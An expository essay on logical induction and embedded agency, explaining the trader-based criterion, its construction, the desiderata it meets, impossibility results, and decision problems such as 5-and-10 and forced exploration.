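# Logical induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism as evidence for a precise theory of embedded rationality

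## What is claimed, and what an existence proof could show

An embedded agent is a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, such as a person, a robot, or a program running on a server that someone can unplug. Such a reasoner has limited computing power, has no fixed boundary between itself and its environment, and may have to reason about itself. The classical theories of rational belief and choice instead describe an ideal reasoner that observes the world from outside and has unlimited time to think. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of embedded agents can be as exact as the classical ones.

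Two pieces of mathematics figure in that disagreement as evidence that they can. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published logical induction, an exact standard for a reasoner that has not yet worked out everything its beliefs imply. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal account of an agent that has to find itself inside a physical theory. People in this debate have taken the two theories as evidence for several different claims, and how much support the theories can give depends on the claim.

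### The ideal reasoner and the embedded one

The ideal reasoner is a Bayesian. It assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world and updates them as observations come in. A hypothesis that predicted the observation gains weight, and one that ruled it out drops to zero. The reasoner then chooses the available action with the highest expected reward. The extreme case is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an uncomputable agent that considers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can generate.

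Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant caution that these four difficulties are connected. If the environment is much larger than Emmy, for instance, it may contain copies of her, and then there is no single place where her output enters the world.

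Alexei's position rests on three assumptions, and each of them fails for Emmy.

A theory that treats the world as a function from button presses to outcomes assumes that the agent stands outside the world. Suppose Emmy is a robot, and a second robot runs the same program and has had the same experiences, so it decides whatever Emmy decides. The theory doesn't determine whether Emmy should choose as though she were controlling both robots, because someone must first specify what counts as the agent, and that is the question at issue. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in its environment can overwrite its policy, a protection that no physical computer has.

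Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which world it is in, but not be unsure about arithmetic. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that whenever A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. So if the claim is true, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated a digit of pi. Anyone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly give the claim a probability of about 10%.

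*Logical Induction* (2016) cites Good (1950) and Glymour (1980) for the point that only a logically omniscient reasoner can satisfy both Bayes' theorem and coherence, the requirement that probabilities respect logical relations. A reasoner could ignore an implication until it has seen the proof, but this leaves open what probability it should assign in the meantime. More computing power does not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. A reasoner that runs on a machine must therefore have some inconsistent beliefs, and if it starts from these and simply conditions on each new theorem, its probabilities swing back and forth and never settle.

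The third assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Emmy cannot store an exact model of a world that contains her, so the assumption is false for her. Realizability can also fail for reasons other than size. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of two AIXI agents in one world. Each considers only environments that a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI itself cannot be approximated this way, so neither agent's hypotheses include the world it faces. A Bayesian in this position keeps one guarantee, that its predictions never do worse than those of any hypothesis it considers by more than an amount fixed by that hypothesis's initial weight. But its probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and it may get the causal structure of the world wrong. Every optimality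 result that Demski and Garrabrant knew for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, assumes realizability.

Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way to place AIXI inside its own world, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They considered a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. They proved that along some sequences of actions, the modified agent's probability for these echoed rewards shrinks towards zero, whereas the original AIXI's probability is guaranteed never to drop below some fixed positive number. However, these sequences are uncomputable, an adversary picks them, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one by its own choices. Rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one also restores learning in deterministic environments.

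A more thorough repair uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. It answers at random wherever a definite answer would create a paradox. An AIXI agent with such an oracle can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses, which restores realizability. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but concede a serious limitation, which is that the agent still has unbounded computing power. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, it is still logically omniscient. So a precise theory of agents that model one another already existed, but it did not cover reasoners with limited computing time.

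### Ngo's claim and its restatement

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, gave the name "realism about rationality" to the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum has a precise equation and people can prove things about it, while nobody can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. A realist in this sense expects a simple yet powerful theory of intelligence. Ngo did not share this view.

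He also refused to count brute-force schemes such as AIXI as theories of the required kind. Any example that a realist might offer against him has to meet that standard, so it matters whether an objection applies to a criterion or to an algorithm. A criterion is an exact condition that a reasoner either meets or fails. An algorithm is one way of meeting it, possibly a clumsy and extremely slow one. The objection that an algorithm works by trying everything does not apply to the criterion, which might be simple and informative even if the only known way to satisfy it is brute force.

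In 2020, after an exchange with critics including Demski, Ngo split his claim into two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of how intelligence functions will turn out to be. The second, narrower question, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", is how well defined intelligence is in the limit of perfect rationality. A person can judge one mind more intelligent than another without believing that there is such a thing as a perfectly intelligent mind, just as they can compare two animals for fitness without any notion of a perfectly fit animal.

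By "well defined", Ngo meant well defined by the best understanding anyone will ever reach, not today's. So the lack of a finished theory, in 2020 or now, is rather weak evidence against realism. Ngo's definition also means that an exact theory of some limiting reasoner supports realism only if there is reason to think this reasoner is the limit, rather than one of many a mathematician could have written down.

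### What one example can establish

An existence proof shows that something is possible by producing an instance of it. For example, the number 2 refutes the claim that no even number is prime. This refutation is complete, but it gives no reason to expect another even prime (there is none), and it doesn't show that 2 is useful for anything.

A single example would refute the claim that no exact theory of embedded reasoning is possible, provided that it really is an example. Most of the argument is about whether a proposed theory is exact throughout or leaves the hard part for the user to fill in, whether it describes an embedded reasoner or a dualistic one with a few restrictions, and how much of reasoning it covers. Garrabrant and colleagues offer logical induction as a "partial solution" that captures "a portion" of good reasoning about logical facts, so if the example succeeds, it shows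 that an exact theory of that portion is possible.

In 2018 Ngo was optimistic in general about describing the world with mathematics, but less optimistic about formalising intelligent thought. He never claimed it was impossible, so one example cannot refute his view, though it can make it less probable. How much less depends on how hard the example was to find and how much its inventors could adjust the target as they worked.

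A mathematical theory of embedded rationality could also exist without being useful. According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, which catalogues what the disputants have meant, Ngo doubts that there is such a theory to discover, while Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that having one would help anybody align an AI system. An existence proof would not answer Shah's doubt. Inferring realism from logical induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism therefore requires four separate claims (definability, fruitfulness, uniqueness and usefulness), and each theory has to be assessed on all four.

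Definability is the claim that someone can state an exact standard and that some reasoner can meet it. Full coherence with arithmetic satisfies only the first condition, because it is an exact standard but, by Gödel's theorem, no computable reasoner can meet it. A definition together with a proof that some computable process fits it would support the claim, and the main theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues has this form. A proof that no computable process could fit the definition would count against the claim, as would finding that the definition works only after someone makes an unexplained choice for the reasoner.

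Definability alone is easy to achieve. "Assign probability one half to every sentence" is an exact standard that any computer can meet, but it is worthless. The further claim is fruitfulness, meaning that one standard yields many properties that people wanted for independent reasons. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve such properties. They aimed their criterion at only two of them (that a program can compute the probabilities, and that no efficient bettor can exploit them without limit) and derived the other ten. This is impressive, but they drew up the list themselves, so the properties with a longer history deserve more weight, such as the ban on extreme confidence without proof, which goes back to Carnap in 1962. A standard may also have consequences that almost nobody wants, which would count against it.

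The uniqueness claim is that good standards converge on one ideal. In the 1930s Church, Turing and others defined "computable" in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. This is a large part of why mathematicians believe they discovered the concept rather than invented it. Similar convergence between independent theories of embedded reasoning would be strong evidence for realism. Evidence against realism would be two attractive standards that conflict, or a single standard that many reasoners meet while still disagreeing with one another. AIXI already has a mild form of this problem, because its definition depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer. A perverse choice can give it a prior so lopsided that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls it "dogmatic". Of the four claims, this one is closest to Ngo's 2020 question, because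 a limit that depends on arbitrary choices is not well defined.

The remaining claim is that the standard is useful, meaning that it helps someone predict or build real systems. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who complains to a theorist that an abstract model could never run on a computer. The theorist answers that it was never meant to run, and that its purpose is to help people understand something that also matters for the programs they do run. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist, but they concede that a feature that makes a model impossible to run sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. Further theorems about idealised reasoners cannot settle whether the programmer or the theorist is right in a given case. A prediction about a real system would settle it if the prediction came from the theory and would have been hard to make without it. So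 would a design that works better because its builders knew the theory.

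## Logical induction: a standard for reasoning with limited time

A perfect Bayesian can't be unsure about a digit of pi, so a reasoner who hasn't computed the digit needs another standard for how confident to be. Logical induction supplies a test of the reasoner's beliefs over time, not a formula that turns a claim into a probability. It treats the reasoner's beliefs each day as prices at which the reasoner has to trade. The reasoner passes if no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited money from those prices.

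The idea adapts an argument that Ramsey and de Finetti made for the laws of probability in the 1930s. They pointed out that a person whose odds break those laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But as Eells noted in 1990, a bookie who knows one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can run a Dutch book, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Eells, and Hacking before him, wanted a weaker version of the argument for limited reasoners. *Logical Induction* gives one by restricting the bookie to strategies that a program can work out quickly.

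### Prices, traders and exploitation

The definition starts with a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list Dₙ of proven sentences on each day n. It never removes a sentence, so D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA, the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a database to which mathematicians keep adding machine-checked proofs.

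On each day n the reasoner gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. It has to state these numbers explicitly, because the definition separates what a reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. For example, most people already know that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones to tell whether a sum of fourteen ones is even.

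The probability the reasoner gives a sentence φ is also the price of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. If the probability is 0.75, anyone may buy shares from the reasoner, or sell shares to it, at 75 cents each.

A trader is an algorithm that issues buy and sell orders each day. The orders may depend on all the prices so far, including today's, but the number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may buy more and more of a sentence as its price falls below 50 cents, but it may not jump from selling a share at 50 cents to buying one at 49.99. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, so it can compute for longer on later days.

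Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so there is no single answer to what its holdings are worth. The definition deals with this by looking at every way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the list Dₙ and with the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Each such marking is a plausible world on day n. In a plausible world W, the trader's cash and shares have a definite total value, W(T₁ + … + Tₙ), where Tᵢ stands for its trades on day i. The trader exploits the prices if the set

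{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W a plausible world on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In words, there is some fixed sum that the trader is never down by more than, on any day and in any plausible world, while there is no limit to how far ahead it can get. A sequence of probabilities satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A reasoner whose probabilities satisfy the criterion is a logical inductor.

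Because a trader's holdings are valued in plausible worlds, a trader can profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. A reasoner that keeps offering these prices is exploitable.

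### A reasoner that overprices sevens

Suppose that on each day n a reasoner prices "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, and a trader sells one share, which pays the buyer $1 if the statement is true. The trader gains 30 cents when the digit is not a 7 and loses 70 cents when it is. If 7s come up a tenth of the time, the trader makes an average of 20 cents a share, or about $200 after 1,000 sales. An unlucky start costs the trader only a finite sum, so its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit, and the reasoner fails the criterion. If the reasoner charged 5 cents instead, a trader that bought a share a day would make an average of 5 cents a share. Only a price that settles at 10 cents protects the reasoner from both traders.

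The example needs two repairs before it matches the theorem in *Logical Induction*.

The first repair limits the trader's unsettled bets. Say the trader has sold 1,000 shares, but the deductive process has settled only the first 100 digits, ten of which were 7s. The trader has taken in $300 and paid out $10. In one plausible world, the other 900 digits are all 7s and the trader is $610 down. If the number of unsettled shares keeps growing, so does this worst-case loss, and the trader doesn't count as exploiting anyone, however well it is really doing. The trader in the proof therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. It makes fewer sales, but there is no deadline in the definition, so its profit still grows without limit. It also doesn't have time to search the whole deductive process to find out whether a bet has settled, so it stops after a limited number of steps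 and treats the bet as open if it has found nothing.

The other repair is to the choice of digits. A program can compute the nth digit of pi in time polynomial in n, so an efficient trader could compute the digit before trading, and the reasoner would have to learn the digits instead of pricing each possible value at 10%. The theorem's example therefore uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method of selecting sentences from it, even one that uses the reasoner's prices, finds a selection in which the share of true sentences tends to anything other than p. For any such sequence that a program can generate quickly, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches p. Later, when deduction settles a particular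 digit, the price of the sentence about it goes to 0 or 1.

The 10% depends on the assumption that these remote digits of pi are pseudorandom, which nobody has proved but most people would accept. A more serious limitation is that the criterion requires the reasoner to reach 10% eventually but sets no deadline. A trader that exploits a price of 30 cents on Ackermann digits has to wait for the deductive process to settle one digit before it can bet in full on the next, and the wait for the fifth digit in the sequence would outlast any physical computer.

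### How to construct a logical inductor

The main theorem of *Logical Induction* is that for every deductive process there is a program whose probabilities satisfy the criterion. The claim of definability rests on this existence proof. The program works by simulating the traders and choosing prices that none of them can exploit.

When there is a single trader whose orders for today are a known function of today's prices, the reasoner wants prices at which that trader has nothing to gain. One rule for adjusting prices takes each sentence's price, adds the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices (a negative number if it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, this rule is a continuous map from a cube to itself, with one dimension for each sentence in the orders. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that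 the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged.

At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1, since otherwise the rule would have raised it, and sells a sentence only if its price is 0. Neither trade can make a profit. A trader that buys one share whatever the price has a fixed point at $1. A trader that buys below 40 cents, sells above 40 cents and trades less and less as the price gets close to 40 cents has a fixed point there. A trader that buys one share at any price below 50 cents and sells one at any other price has no fixed point, which is why the definition requires trades to vary continuously with prices.

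The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the program instead goes through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, these gains total at most a dollar.

That takes care of one trader, but the reasoner has to be safe from all the efficient ones at once. The construction therefore pools their orders and treats the pool as a single trader. In such a pool, a trader that loses money without limit would hide the winnings of another, so the construction first gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down its orders whenever they could take its losses past b in some plausible world. It does this for every whole number b. A trader that exploits the prices has limited losses by definition, so for some b the budget never changes its trades.

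The pool must include every efficient trader. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the construction pairs every program with every polynomial and stops the program when it reaches the time limit the polynomial sets. The resulting list contains every efficient trader at least once. Trader k joins the pool on day k, and its version with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. These weights shrink quickly enough that the whole pool can never lose more than $2. If any efficient trader exploited the prices, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profit, minus at most $2, so the pool would exploit the prices too. But on each day n, the reasoner works out the pool's orders and sets prices at which the pool can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The pool's total gain therefore never exceeds $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

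The reasoner avoids exploitation because it has far more computing time than any trader it faces. On day n it can run the first n traders before choosing its prices, while each trader is limited to its own polynomial running time. So the theorem shows that a reasoner can be safe from traders with less computing time than it has, but there is no corresponding guarantee against traders with as much.

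The construction relies on the same kind of brute force that led Ngo to dismiss AIXI as a theory of intelligence. But the criterion itself doesn't involve pools or budgets, and the properties below hold for any sequence of probabilities that satisfies it.

### Which desiderata follow

*Logical Induction* collects 17 conditions that philosophers and computer scientists have placed on good reasoning about logical facts.

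| | Desideratum | What it requires | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computable approximability | A program can compute the probabilities and refine them | Yes, by design |
| 2 | Coherence in the limit | With endless time, beliefs are logically consistent | Yes |
| 3 | Approximate coherence | Beliefs roughly respect logical relations before the proofs arrive | Yes |
| 4 | Statistical patterns | An unpredictable claim gets the rate at which similar claims are true | Yes |
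| 5 | Calibration | About 80% of the claims given 80% are true | Yes, with a qualification |
| 6 | Non-dogmatism | No lasting certainty without proof | Yes |
| 7 | Uniform non-dogmatism | Some probability for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | Yes |
| 8 | Universal inductivity | With endless time, beliefs match or beat Solomonoff's ideal sequence predictor | Yes |
| 9 | Approximate Bayesianism | Conditional probabilities roughly obey Bayes' theorem | Yes |
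| 10 | Introspection | The reasoner knows what it knows | Yes |
| 11 | Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later beliefs to be more accurate | Yes |
| 12 | Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book in practice | Yes, by design |
| 13 | Gaifman inductivity | Belief in "every x has this property" approaches certainty as the reasoner sees all the examples | No |
| 14 | Efficiency | The method is fast enough to use | No |
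| 15 | Decision rationality | The reasoner thinks about the claims that matter for a decision, and no longer than it needs to | No |
| 16 | Counterpossible questions | Sensible answers about what would follow from a falsehood | Unclear |
| 17 | Old evidence | Facts already known can support a newly invented theory | Unclear |

Most of the proofs of properties 2 to 11 work the same way. They assume that the prices lack the property, then describe an efficient trader that would get rich as a result. For example, if the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. It has to hold at most one share at a time, because buying ten shares, then a hundred, then a thousand would expose it to larger and larger risks. The prices of a logical inductor must therefore converge. If the price of a theorem converged to less than $1, a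 trader could wait for the proof and then profit by buying a share every day. This argument and a similar one for pairs of mutually exclusive sentences show that the prices are coherent in the limit.

The argument for non-dogmatism uses a slightly different trader. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, and its price sinks towards zero. A trader with $1 buys one share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit. Since nothing ever refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which each share is worth $1. The price therefore can't go to zero. The reasoner never actually pays anyone, because φ is never proved. The traditional warning that the victim of a Dutch book loses real money therefore doesn't apply here, and the best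 argument for this part of the definition is that it gives the right result.

These results concern the limit, and they would be of little interest if the reasoner were unreasonable until then. A program could end up certain of every theorem, and of nothing else, by giving each sentence probability 0 until a proof turned up and then changing it to 1. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to believe things before anyone has proved them. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. For each particular n, PA can prove that the output on n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program, but this might take vastly longer than n days, even though the sentence itself is quick to write down. If the reasoner kept pricing these sentences too low, a trader could buy one, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. So the price of the nth sentence on day n has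 to approach $1, however slow the proofs are. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones. The same kind of trader forces the reasoner's probabilities for the three outputs to add up to about 1, even when it has no idea which is correct.

The calibration guarantee is weaker than the table suggests. For example, sentences might come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block asserts that the same remote digit of pi is even, with a different digit for each block. A reasoner that can't predict the digit should give each sentence 50%. But each block is larger than all the earlier ones combined, so after a long true block the reasoner has given 50% to sentences that were nearly all true, and after the next false block the record swings the other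 way. The theorem therefore guarantees calibration only when the fraction of true sentences converges. Otherwise, the reasoner's record repeatedly returns to good calibration but may be far off in between. A stronger guarantee applies when the reasoner can find out how its earlier predictions turned out before making the next one.

The number of properties also slightly overstates the evidence, because some are closely related. Uniform non-dogmatism strengthens non-dogmatism, and approximate coherence extends limit coherence to finite times. Still, it isn't obvious why a rule about betting losses should yield both the 10% probabilities for remote digits of pi and Solomonoff-style prediction of arbitrary sequences.

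*Inductive Coherence* (2016), an earlier paper by some of the same people, looked for computable approximations to coherent probabilities by imposing conditions directly. The probability of a contradiction must go to zero, probabilities must converge along any quickly computable chain of sentences in which each implies the next, and for three sentences of which exactly one is true, their probabilities must approach a total of 1. These conditions are enough for coherence in the limit. Every logical inductor meets them, and *Logical Induction* calls its own criterion much stronger. The market test therefore implies a standard that some of its inventors had already developed in a different way, which is mild evidence that the test wasn't tailored to a single purpose.

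### Demands that no program can meet together

No algorithm can satisfy all 17 desiderata. According to *Logical Induction*, computable approximability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman inductivity (numbers 1, 2 and 13) can't hold together. The paper also reports a 2013 proof by Sawin and Demski that no program can approximate an ideal set of beliefs that is non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive and coherent even in a very weak sense.

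The conflict is surprising, since Gaifman inductivity seems like a weak condition. A person who has seen that every number has some property should be sure that every number has it. A proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows why the condition is so strong. The proof uses a more general form of it, in which the probability of "some number has property F" must equal the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 or 1 has F", "0, 1 or 2 has F" and so on. It combines this with ordinary coherence, so every theorem of PA gets probability 1.

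The argument starts with a property F that a program can check. If some number has F, PA can prove this by exhibiting the number, so the claim gets probability 1. If no number has F, PA refutes each case, each finite "or" of cases gets probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition the existence claim gets 0 too. The reasoner is therefore certain and correct about every existence claim of this kind, and about every opposite claim of the form "no number has F", whether or not a proof exists. The same step works for claims with one more layer, such as "there is a number x that stands in relation R to every number y", and for any number of further layers. So the reasoner gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem on truth, no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths. But a formula can define anything that a program converges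 to, so no program converges to these probabilities.

A theorist therefore has to give something up. In 2013 Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities for logical sentences that *Logical Induction* calls "quite desirable" but that no program can approximate. Logical induction keeps computability and gives up Gaifman inductivity. The drawback shows in the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that no number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. Assuming the claim is true, a program can confirm it for each number in turn. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove the claim, so by non-dogmatism a logical inductor working from PA must converge to a probability below 1, even if it checks numbers forever.

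This is a setback for the claim of uniqueness, because two things that people wanted from good reasoning are incompatible. A realist can reasonably reply that an embedded reasoner runs on a machine, so it's unfair to hold it to a condition that no machine can satisfy. The construction proves that the first twelve conditions can be satisfied together once number 13, Gaifman inductivity, is removed. I find this reply convincing for Gaifman inductivity, but it doesn't show that only one standard satisfies the twelve. Whether logical induction describes the limit of rationality is a separate dispute.

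### What it costs

The introduction to *Logical Induction* acknowledges that the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't choose what to think about, and that its good properties hold either in the limit or asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds". The paper later states that logical inductors aren't meant for practical use and that the right comparison is Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which no computer can run.

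The construction is wasteful. To set one day's prices, the program tries lists of rational numbers and checks each list against every way of marking the sentences in the pool's orders true or false. With 60 sentences, there are more than 10¹⁸ ways. *Logical Induction* doesn't give a running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers, which the definitions leave open.

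Garrabrant and colleagues remark that polynomial time isn't crucial to the definition, so the criterion can be made easier to meet by giving traders less time to compute. If traders had to finish within a multiple of n² steps, the resulting reasoners would run faster but notice fewer patterns. The criterion is really a family of criteria, with one for each choice of deductive process and each limit on the traders.

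The more serious problem is that the criterion constrains prices only in the limit. If you replace a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. It could give every sentence probability 0 for the first million days. So no one can tell whether a reasoner meets the criterion by watching it for a finite time, and a theorem that prices "approach" the right value is compatible with useless prices for as long as anyone will observe them.

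*Logical Induction* proves that no program can compute, for every theorem and margin of error, how long to wait until a logical inductor's price for the theorem stays within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem, by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof, and succeeds if the sentence is a theorem. The other looks for a day when the waiting time for some margin has passed but the price is still outside that margin. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its price settles below $1 by non-dogmatism, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always finish, so together they would decide theoremhood, which is impossible for a theory as strong as PA.

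The argument applies to any program whose probabilities converge to 1 for every theorem and to something less for every other sentence, whether or not the program uses markets or traders. A rival theory that kept desiderata 1, 2 and 6 would therefore face the same obstacle. The argument does not rule out useful bounds on narrower classes of sentences. *Logical Induction* suggests the trade-off between running time and speed of convergence as a source of open problems.

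Mercier and colleagues judge this kind of guarantee more harshly, though they don't discuss logical induction. They drop the Gaifman condition and ask how close a program can come to probabilities that give 1 to every theorem of PA and add up properly for mutually exclusive sentences. No program can compute such probabilities. If one could, it could go through the sentences one by one, always choosing the sentence or its negation, whichever kept the probability of everything chosen so far above zero. It would then list a complete and consistent extension of PA, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. A program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to such probabilities, but there is no way to tell at any stage how close the guesses are, or even whether they are too high or too low.

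Mercier and colleagues regard this as no better, for finite beings, than having no definition at all. They also answer the objection that statisticians rely on large-sample results all the time. Those results come with rates of convergence, which a sensible scientist checks before trusting the method on a finite sample. They end by asking for a middle ground, a computable probability function that learns logical relations as it goes.

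Logical induction is a candidate for that middle ground. Its daily prices are computable, and they come to conform to logical relations between sentences long before proofs are available. But the objection about rates applies to it in full, because if a logical inductor prices a conjecture at 97 cents today, there is no guarantee about how close that is to the price it will eventually settle on.

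## Choosing actions with uncertain logical beliefs

A logical inductor learns what its own prices are and expects its later prices to be more accurate. To choose the action with the highest expected payoff, an agent built from it would also need counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it took actions that it may not in fact take. Accurate beliefs about itself don't supply these claims and can even make them harder to get right, because an agent that is sure it won't take some action can accept almost anything about what would follow if it did.

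### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, an agent that wants money may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table. The wiki page *5-and-10* describes the problem informally. The agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, concludes that $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it.

Demski and Garrabrant work through a version in which every step is valid. Their agent knows its own source code and searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5 I get x dollars, and if I take the 10 I get y dollars". It takes the 5 if it finds a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get $0".

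If the agent finds a proof of S, it takes the 5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10 and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. PA can verify this argument that S is true if the agent can find a proof of it. By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a sentence is true whenever PA proves it, then PA can prove the sentence. So S has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.

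Everything the agent proved is true. Because the agent doesn't take the $10, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is true as a material conditional, but that isn't a reason to refuse the $10.

Theorists block such spurious proofs with the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If PA is consistent, an agent with this rule can't prove that it won't take the 10, because the proof would make it take the 10. The argument for S fails because PA can't prove that the rule won't apply.

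### The same mistake with probabilities

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, argued that a logical inductor isn't safe from a trick with proofs, even though it has degrees of belief and can learn from experience. Each day, his agent uses the inductor to estimate its payoff given that it takes the 5 and given that it takes the 10, then takes the one with the higher expected payoff. The payoff is the amount it takes. He sketched a logical inductor for which this agent keeps taking the 5.

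The inductor is like the one Garrabrant and colleagues constructed, except that a single trader starts with most of the wealth. This trader spends its money on conditional contracts, which are bets that return the stake if their condition turns out false. It bets that the payoff is $5 if the agent takes the 5 and $0 if the agent takes the 10, and no other trader has enough money to move the prices much. So the agent takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate and it gets its stake back on the bets about the 10, so it loses nothing and makes the same bets the next day.

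The logical induction criterion permits this because a conditional probability is a ratio of two prices, and the ratio can be badly wrong when both prices are tiny. Suppose the inductor prices "the agent takes the 10" at a tenth of a cent, and "the agent takes the 10 and receives $10" at a hundredth of a cent. The ratio is 10%, so if the only other possible payoff is nothing, the expected payoff from the 10 is $1, less than $5. The second price ought to equal the first, but it's off by less than a tenth of a cent. Both prices and the error can go to zero while the ratio stays at 10%.

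A comment on Garrabrant's post points out that an inductor could solve this problem if it gave probability 1 to anything with a proof, since it's easy to prove that taking the 10 pays $10. But the example represents harder decisions, where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

The same construction, with a wealthy trader that bets accurately on both bills, gives an inductor whose agent takes the 10. If the sketch is right, two reasoners can both satisfy the criterion and settle on opposite answers to an easy question. The criterion would still be an exact standard for beliefs that a program meets, but adding "maximise expected payoff" wouldn't make it a standard for choices.

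### Forced exploration

Garrabrant considers a remedy common in machine learning, which is to make the agent experiment. Every day, it takes each possible action with some small probability ε, regardless of what it expects. The agent now occasionally takes the 10, and on those days the trader that bets on a payoff of $0 loses money. The agent learns, and in the long run takes the 10 on all but about a fraction ε of days.

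An agent that explores forever will eventually try every available action, including pressing a button that destroys the world (an example from Demski's 2021 *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*).

Exploration also misleads the agent when other parts of the world respond to predictions of its behaviour. Garrabrant changes the payoff so that the agent gets the bill it takes and a much larger reward for being likely to take the 5. Suppose the bonus is $100 times the probability that the inductor gives to the agent taking the 5, and ε is 1%. An agent that almost always takes the 5 earns about $5 + $99 = $104. When it explores and takes the 10, it earns $109, because the inductor can't predict when it will explore, so the bonus stays the same. The agent concludes that the 10 is better and switches. The inductor's probability for the 5 then falls to about 1%, the bonus falls to about $1, and the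 agent ends up with $11 a day. It never discovers its mistake, because exploring with the 5 now earns it only $6.

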